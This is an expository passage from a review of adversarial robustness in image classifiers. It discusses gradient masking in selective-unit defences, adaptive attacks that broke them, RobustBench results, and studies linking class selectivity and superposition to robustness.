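A gradient-based attack can miss a small harmful change when a network uses JumpReLU gates. Just below a gate's threshold, the slope is 0, so the attacker can't tell from the gradient that raising the response slightly would make the output jump.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call missing or incorrect gradients of this kind "shattered". They also describe masking caused by randomness, which makes each gradient reflect a single random draw, and by long repeated computations, which can make gradients vanish or explode. Selective designs are prone to all three problems because gates have flat ranges and jumps, some flexible layers draw their thresholds at random, and layers of competing neurons often need many steps to settle.

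Saturating units have flat responses too. A sigmoid's slope, s × (1 − s), is almost zero when its output s is close to 0 or 1. When the weighted sum of its inputs is 20, s is 0.999999998. A computer using 32-bit numbers rounds this to 1, so the calculated slope is exactly zero. But if the weights are large, a small change to the image could still move the sum from 20 to −20 and switch the unit off.

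Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, proposed pushing a network's units into these flat ranges. In most of their trials, even a 1,000-step attack did not fool the saturated network. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, then trained a small network of the same kind. It was 96.6% accurate under a one-step attack, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary network. But for 97.9% of the images, the gradient was exactly zero, so the attack had not changed the image. When they calculated the gradients from a copy of the network with gentler slopes, accuracy fell to 1.7%. They didn't have the original code, so they could not be certain that the original networks would fail in the same way.

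Masking was common among early defences. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of these completely and one partially, while adversarial training held up much better.

### The k-winners-take-all network

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, disrupted the gradient on purpose. They replaced the ReLU after each layer with the rule

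output = y if y is among the k largest responses in the layer, and 0 otherwise.

In their most robust networks, k was 10% of the layer's units. This is a very direct form of competition.

Suppose a layer has four units and k is 2. A unit in the next layer gives them weights of (1, 1, −1, 1).

| Responses | After the rule | Next unit's weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2.01, 2.00, 1 | 3, 2.01, 0, 0 | 5.01 |
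| 3, 2.01, 2.02, 1 | 3, 0, 2.02, 0 | 0.98 |

A change of 0.02 in one response switches the winner and lowers the next unit's sum by about 4. With ReLUs, the sum would change by only 0.02.

Xiao and colleagues proved that when a layer is wide enough, a very small change to the direction of its input will probably alter the set of winners. An attacker's gradient is therefore valid only in a tiny region. Changing the network's weights alters the winners much less often, so training still works. They said they aimed to make adversarial examples hard to find, not to eliminate them.

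In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested whether adversarial examples were really so hard to find. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when each pixel can change by up to about 8/255.

| Training | ReLU, original attacks (%) | k-winners-take-all, claimed (%) | k-winners-take-all, re-evaluated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
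| Ordinary | 0.0 | 13.1 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 43.6 | 50.0 | 0.16 |

(One version of the original paper gives 50.7% instead of 50.0%.)

The original attacks took only 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues first ran a standard attack for 400 steps. Its progress fluctuated wildly, and it seemed to find errors by chance. They then plotted the network's class scores as they changed an image by at most 0.1%. The scores stayed roughly level, jumped, and levelled off again. A gradient describes only the plateau the image is on. When the researchers instead estimated the average slope over a wider neighbourhood, the attack fooled the network on almost every image.

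So the competition had hidden the errors without moving them further away. Tramèr and colleagues suspect the jumps may even create new errors where an ordinary network would be confident and correct.

The rule also ruined adversarial training, which works only if the attack finds images that the network gets wrong. The jagged response kept the attack from finding them, so the network learned to resist a weak attack but had almost no protection against a stronger one.

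This failure doesn't rule out every form of competition. In the locally competitive algorithm, a new winner's response starts near zero instead of at its full value, but responses in the Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network can jump.

### What would a convincing test include?

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack causes more errors than an attack with many steps.
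- An attack that doesn't use gradients causes more errors than one that does.
- Random changes cause errors that the gradient attack missed.
- An attack with no size limit doesn't always succeed.
- Raising the size limit doesn't cause more errors.

The last two are easy to check. If an attacker can change every pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, any image can become uniform grey. The network then gives every image the same label, so its accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 10%. A higher figure means the attack is failing. Testing several perturbation sizes also shows how quickly accuracy falls. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), for example, reports accuracy at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

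A defence can show none of these signs and still mask its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn against treating the list as a conclusive test, especially for defences that add random noise.

Attacks that don't use a network's gradients are a useful check because gradient masking doesn't directly affect them. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested nine defences this way, including k-winners-take-all, and found that seven improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network. The choice of attack matters, though. Xiao and colleagues had used images designed to fool other networks, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that such attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or lower.

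AutoAttack combines several of these checks with fixed settings, which makes results easier to compare. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes its four attacks: two versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step sizes, an attack that searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the gradient-free Square Attack.

However, AutoAttack is not designed around any particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen of the defences they studied, although almost all of the original papers had tried to adapt their attacks to the defence. They conclude that adapting an attack can't be automated, because someone has to work out which part of the defence obstructs the attack and find a way around it.

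As in tests on corrupted images, a fair comparison also needs networks with similar clean accuracy.

### Recent tests of brain-inspired defences

The clearest recent example is "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that draws on ideas about human vision. It gives a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and collects class scores from several layers. Before choosing a class, it subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, does the same for each class, and ignores the most favourable of the resulting scores.

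Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that the defence's randomness and its rule for combining scores both masked the gradients. Under AutoAttack, their copy of the defence was 61.8% accurate on CIFAR-10. Attacks adapted to the defence reduced this to 10.9%, and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 47.9% to 13.6%. The researchers tested only 100 images from each dataset, but the drops are far too large to be due to chance.

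The defence had seemed credible partly because unlimited attacks on it produced images that resembled the target class. Paiton and colleagues saw a similar resemblance when they attacked sparse coding networks on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues show that attacks can produce such images even when a network has little robustness, so the resemblance is weak support for the claim that selective neurons force an attacker to make large changes.

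An earlier version of this re-evaluation had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. The defence's co-designer, Stanislav Fort, found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version.

Spiking networks are harder to test because a pulse either occurs or doesn't, which leaves no useful slope for an attack to follow. Researchers train these networks with an invented smooth slope, and many then use the same slope to attack them. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that this can produce ineffective attacks, and tries several slopes for each image. The test of the gated spiking neuron had a more basic problem, since each step of its attack was larger than the total change the attack was allowed to make.

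Robustness is also difficult to measure in brain-inspired networks that learn from local signals instead of exact gradients. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) reports that standard attacks may overestimate these networks' robustness because the gradients pass through random matrices. However, it suggests that firing thresholds and recurrent activity may provide some real protection.

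### How do the selective designs compare?

The table applies these standards to the main designs. The last column lists tests that have not been run on a design and questions that its published results leave open.

| Design | Held up against | Failed or weakened against | Not faced, or still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | Gradient attacks with few steps | Adapted attack | – |
| MeanSparse gate | AutoAttack, Square Attack, its designers' own adapted attack | Later adapted attacks | ImageNet gain under those attacks |
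| Sparse coding layers | Attacks with little knowledge of the layer | Attacks with full knowledge of it | Strong attacks on several competing layers |
| Layer with fixed covariability | Strong gradient attack at several sizes, mostly by small margins | – | Attack designed on a version with fewer steps |
| Hebbian/anti-Hebbian blocks | AutoAttack at 2/255 | Equal clean accuracy | Changes of 8/255 |
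| Tilted exponential layer | Attacks at 2/255 | Equal clean accuracy | Changes of 8/255 |
| Max-of-weighted-distance units | Mathematical proof on MNIST | Attack with more useful gradients | Photographs |
| Finite Gaussian neurons | One-step attack, by rejecting every image | Projected gradient descent on speech | – |
| JumpReLU gate | Seven-step attack at 0.01 | Stronger search for small changes, which removed most of the gain | Changes of 8/255 |
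| Flexible layer | 20-step attack | Attack designed on another network | Attack adapted to its switch |
| Product units (FP-nets) | One-step attack at 1/255 | – | Attacks with many steps |
| CIM units and Min-Nets | – | – | Any adversarial attack |
| Gated spiking neurons | Poorly tuned attack | – | Attacks that try several slopes |

The max-of-weighted-distance units have the firmest result, because a proof covers every possible attack within the limit, but that result is only for handwritten digits. On photographs, the tilted exponential layer has the largest gain that no later test in the table has overturned. That gain is for changes a quarter of the usual size, and the layer lowers clean accuracy by 4 points.

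### The comparison with adversarial training

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their lowest known accuracy under attack. This is usually the AutoAttack figure, unless someone has found a stronger attack. These are some of its entries for CIFAR-10, where attacks can change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Lowest known accuracy under attack (%) |
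|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Best adversarial training, 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 79.28 | 7.40 |

This k-winners-take-all network had been 18.50% accurate under AutoAttack alone. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the best network first in the rankings.

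The gains from selective units alone are much smaller. At a perturbation size of 2/255, the tilted exponential layer reached 41.5% accuracy, compared with 72.8% for adversarial training without the layer. At 8/255, a sparse coding layer left accuracy close to zero.

However, Stalder and colleagues estimate that adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training, and the best network also used 300 million extra synthetic images. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change it trains on. A selective layer could therefore be valuable if it added protection to an adversarially trained network, or achieved the same protection with less computation or data.

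MeanSparse, the gate that blocks small deviations from a channel's average, still helped against an attack that Amini and colleagues designed to get around it, so it looked like the best example of robustness that survives stronger attacks. But RobustBench now includes results from attacks that replace the gate's zero slope with a more useful one when calculating the gradient.

| Data and network (accuracy under attack, %) | Without the gate | With the gate, AutoAttack | With the gate, strongest known attack |
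|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

The last row comes from RobustBench's separate ranking for CIFAR-100. In all three cases, the gated network is slightly less accurate than the ungated one under the stronger attack. The apparent gains of 1 to 2 points therefore came from gradient masking. Amini and colleagues also used AutoAttack to measure their gain on ImageNet, so that gain may disappear too.

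*Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis, 2021) combines competition with randomness by dividing each layer into small groups of units and drawing one winner at random from each group. *Rethinking Bayesian Learning for Data Analysis* (2022) reports 82.60% accuracy under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained network of this type. That is almost 9 points above the best ungated network on RobustBench, so the claim needs strong evidence.

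The review notes that the changing outputs obstruct the attacker, which describes gradient masking. The networks also did well when the attack averaged over the randomness, but Tramèr and colleagues found that an attack on another randomised defence needed a different objective as well as averaging. RobustBench can't settle the matter, because its rules exclude networks that use randomness or run an optimisation loop for each image, as many sparse coding layers do.

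Stalder and colleagues also suspected masking in the smoothing filter of their own defence, which adds noise to an image and then smooths it. They designed an attack to bypass this masking. Under this attack, the unusually large gains at bigger perturbation sizes disappeared, but the defence still outperformed adversarial training alone. This suggests that some of the benefit is real, although it comes from filtering the image and not from selective units.

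*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a 4.99% improvement against a combination of attacks from adding its method to an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The method strengthens some activity and weakens some, so even if the improvement held against every later attack, it would not show that suppression was responsible.

The tilted exponential layer may be more promising, since it made an adversarially trained network more accurate under a kind of attack it had not trained on. An attack adapted to the layer's threshold, like the one that removed MeanSparse's advantage, would be a good test of whether this broader protection is real.

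## Are networks with more class-selective units more robust?

Leavitt and Morcos trained networks of ordinary weighted-sum units while rewarding or penalising class selectivity. Lower class selectivity made the networks more accurate on corrupted images but more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. This seems to count against making units more selective as a general way to improve robustness, but class selectivity is only one of the properties called selectivity.

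### Turning class selectivity up or down

The class selectivity index compares a unit's highest class average with the mean of its other class averages. Suppose a unit's average response is 0.8 to cats, 0.3 to dogs, 0.2 to trucks and 0.1 to ships. The mean of the last three is 0.2, so the index is (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6. If the response to dogs rose to 0.8, the index would fall to 0.37, although the unit would separate animals from vehicles better. A low index therefore doesn't mean a unit is uninformative.

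To control the index, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks to minimise

(classification loss) − α × (mean index).

They averaged the index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that deeper layers, which have more units, would not dominate the average. The loss term rewards class selectivity when α is positive and penalises it when α is negative. At an α of −2, for example, lowering the mean index from 0.4 to 0.3 reduces the loss by 0.2. The term excludes the final layer, whose units have to be class-selective for the network to classify anything.

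The researchers trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet and a smaller ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They repeated the training for each setting from 20 random starting points, or five for ResNet-50.

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, networks needed little class selectivity to classify clean images accurately. Reducing selectivity raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy by over 2%. ResNet-20 lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2% when selectivity fell almost to zero. Increasing selectivity significantly lowered accuracy in every network.

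Meta AI (2020) asked why networks learn class selectivity at all if they perform well without it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) offers a partial answer. Removing class-selective neurons did more damage in the first passes through the training data than later, so these neurons may mainly help a network start learning.

### Better on corruption, worse under attack

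On corrupted Tiny ImageNet images, ResNet-18's average accuracy rose from 13.5% with no selectivity term to 17% when selectivity was penalized (α = −2), with gains on all 15 types of corruption. ResNet-50 improved on 14 of the 15, and ResNet-20 improved on 14 of the 19 types for CIFAR-10. Rewarding selectivity either made no difference or lowered accuracy.

Some of this gain reflects better classification overall. In a shorter version of the work, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), the gain on Tiny ImageNet was as much as 4%. When the researchers divided each ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images by its clean accuracy, lower selectivity still raised this ratio for 12 of the 15 corruption types. Resistance to corruption therefore improved too, though the best ResNet-18 still misclassified 83% of corrupted images.

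Under adversarial attack, by contrast, networks with lower selectivity lost more accuracy as the attack grew stronger. This held for both the one-step fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. The pattern was less consistent for the most selective ResNet-20 networks, probably because they were already much less accurate on clean images.

The iterated attack was fairly gentle. Its limit was a change of 16/255 per pixel, but each step was only 0.0001, so reaching that limit would take more than 600 steps. The 40-step version that Leavitt and Morcos used to study activity inside the networks could change a pixel by at most 0.004, or about 1/255.

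They checked for gradient masking by designing images to fool networks trained without the selectivity term, then testing the other networks on those images. Highly selective networks again resisted strong attacks better, so masking can't explain the whole effect. But transferred attacks are often weak, and a gradient-free attack or AutoAttack would be more convincing. Selectivity made no difference on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify.

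Training for robustness also changed class selectivity. AugMix, which improves corruption robustness, lowered it, while adversarial training raised it. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that selectivity and robustness affect each other. However, these training methods change many other things about a network, so these experiments can't show that robustness itself altered selectivity.

### Why might the two kinds of robustness diverge?

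Leavitt and Morcos suggest that spreading information about a class over many units dilutes the effect of corruption. Independent noise in the units would largely cancel out, as it does across the inputs to a weighted sum, but an adversary can push all the units in the same direction.

This explains why spreading information out might help only against corruption, but not why attacks should do more damage than before, so the researchers looked for other differences between the networks.

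Small changes to the input changed the output less in highly selective networks, which Leavitt and Morcos take as a reason for these networks' adversarial robustness. On its own, this is weak evidence, because halving every class score would halve the change in output without altering any decision.

They also measured how much each unit's sensitivity to small input changes varied from image to image. Suppose one unit has a sensitivity of 1 for each of four images, while another has a sensitivity of 4 for one image and 0 for the rest. Their average sensitivity is the same, but an attacker can exploit the first unit on any image and the second on only one. Units in selective networks varied more, like the second unit. Lower selectivity may therefore give an attacker more units to exploit on any given image.

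The last measurement was the dimensionality of each layer's activity, which is the number of independent patterns of variation needed to account for 95% of the total variance. For a layer of 100 units, that number is 1 if the units always rise and fall together, and 95 if they vary independently and by equal amounts.

Less selective networks had higher-dimensional activity throughout ResNet-20 and in roughly the first nine layers of ResNet-18. Leavitt and Morcos subtracted the activity for clean images from the activity for altered ones and measured the dimensionality of the difference. This dimensionality was also higher in less selective networks, and in early layers it was much higher for adversarial changes than for corruption. They argue that corruption spreads through many directions, most of which matter little to the classification, whereas an attack targets the ones that matter.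 More dimensions would then give an attack more directions to use.

The evidence for this account is weaker than the evidence for the split. The researchers set α directly, so the training term caused the changes in accuracy, but they only observed that dimensionality and sensitivity changed along with α. To show that the effect works through dimensionality, someone would have to change dimensionality while holding class selectivity fixed.

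### Does the result count against selective units?

We can infer very little from class selectivity about how sharply a unit should respond to its pattern. The index uses a filter's response averaged over the whole image, then over all the images in a class. A filter that responds with 10 at one position in a hundred and 0 elsewhere gets the same average as one that responds with 0.1 everywhere. The index also misses sharp tuning to patterns that many classes share, such as corners.

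The networks all used the same kind of weighted-sum unit, so changing α did not curve any unit's iso-response surfaces with respect to its inputs from the layer below. The trade-off also does not extend to every kind of sparse activity. The Hebbian and tilted exponential layers produce sparse, strong activations, and they raised accuracy under both noise and attack. The result is more relevant to designs that tie units to classes, such as gates that strengthen or weaken channels according to the predicted class.

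### Units with a single meaning

Interpretability researchers call a unit monosemantic if it responds to one recognisable thing, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. A wheel detector is monosemantic but not very class-selective, since cars, trucks and bicycles all have wheels.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, tested whether class-selective units make a network more robust. They trained a ResNet-18 without labels and made its final features more monosemantic, either by forbidding negative feature values during training or by adding a sparse autoencoder afterwards, which rewrites the features using a few active units. They then trained a simple classifier on the features, with some of the labels wrong. The table shows accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

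| Features (accuracy, %) | Correct labels | 50% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8 | 56.4 | 34.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.2 | 59.7 | 45.9 |
| Non-negative training | 66.7 | 62.3 | 48.1 |

The monosemantic features barely reduced accuracy when the labels were correct, and they improved it more as more of the labels were wrong. (Even with 90% wrong labels, the correct class is still the most common label for each kind of image.) Wrong training labels are a different problem from altered images, but the same features also improved accuracy on noisy images when the classifier had learned from correct labels. The main experiments did not include adversarial attacks.

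This result seems to contradict Leavitt and Morcos. Zhang and colleagues score a unit by the share of its activating images that come from their most common class, which is close to class selectivity, and higher scores went with better resistance to noise. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues changed only the final features, while Leavitt and Morcos changed the average selectivity over all the earlier layers. Both of the new methods also set many weak responses to zero, which could remove noise regardless of what the units represent.

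### When a network has more features than units

Many units may be polysemantic because the network has more to represent than it has units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can store extra features as overlapping directions in their activity, an arrangement called superposition. It works well when few features are active at once. The cost is interference, because activating one feature slightly activates the others that overlap with it:

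reading of a feature = its own activation + sum of (each other feature's activation × overlap).

If a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, raising those 50 by 0.1 each raises its reading by 0.5. Weighted sums have the same weakness, because many small, coordinated changes add up. The locally competitive algorithm subtracts this kind of interference but still failed against fully informed attacks, so removing interference from one layer evidently isn't enough.

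Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Vulnerability dipped when the network arranged its features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

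They could not control superposition directly in a real ResNet-18, but they found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the network's last stage, attacked images also activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as clean images did. That fits the theory, but it could also mean that the autoencoder describes unusual activity poorly.

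Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner experiment in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their small networks received evidence for several classes and had to choose the class with the largest total. The correct answer can be recalculated after any change to the input, so an attack counted only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network represented the classes at right angles to one another, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any size. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and they closely matched the best attack calculated from the overlaps between the classes' directions.

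Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the class scores. They used the overlaps between classes to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but fell to 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class.

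That correlation describes the structure of successful attacks and does not measure how many attacks succeed. Attacks still worked on the networks with ten dimensions, even though interference predicted little of the attacks' structure there. The researchers therefore claim that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary.

Stevinson and colleagues found that fewer dimensions meant more interference, whereas Leavitt and Morcos linked fewer dimensions to greater adversarial robustness. The findings are compatible because they concern different layers and different comparisons. Leavitt and Morcos found the relationship mainly in early layers, while Stevinson and colleagues squeezed the classes together just before the final decision. Interference depends on how many features share the dimensions, so low dimensionality alone doesn't make a network robust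 or vulnerable.

### Selectivity in larger models

Averages over all units may also become less informative as networks grow. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) studied language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. It looked for "Rosetta Neurons", which respond to the same inputs in independently trained models. Their number grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so a model with ten times as many neurons would have only three to five times as many Rosetta Neurons.

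These shared neurons became more selective with scale. In language models, their outputs favoured a smaller set of words, and in vision models, an AI judge more often found a single visual feature in the images that activated them. The remaining neurons stayed much less selective or became less so. Dravid and colleagues explain this as features competing for limited space, with the most useful ones represented by nearly dedicated neurons and the rest remaining in superposition.

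The work concerns selectivity rather than robustness, and its measures differ from the class selectivity index. But it shows a problem with controlling a network's mean selectivity. If a tenth of the units score 0.9 and the others score 0.2, the mean is 0.27, the same as if every unit scored 0.27. A penalty on the mean could leave the most selective units almost unchanged in one network and make them much less selective in another, and these changes might affect robustness differently.
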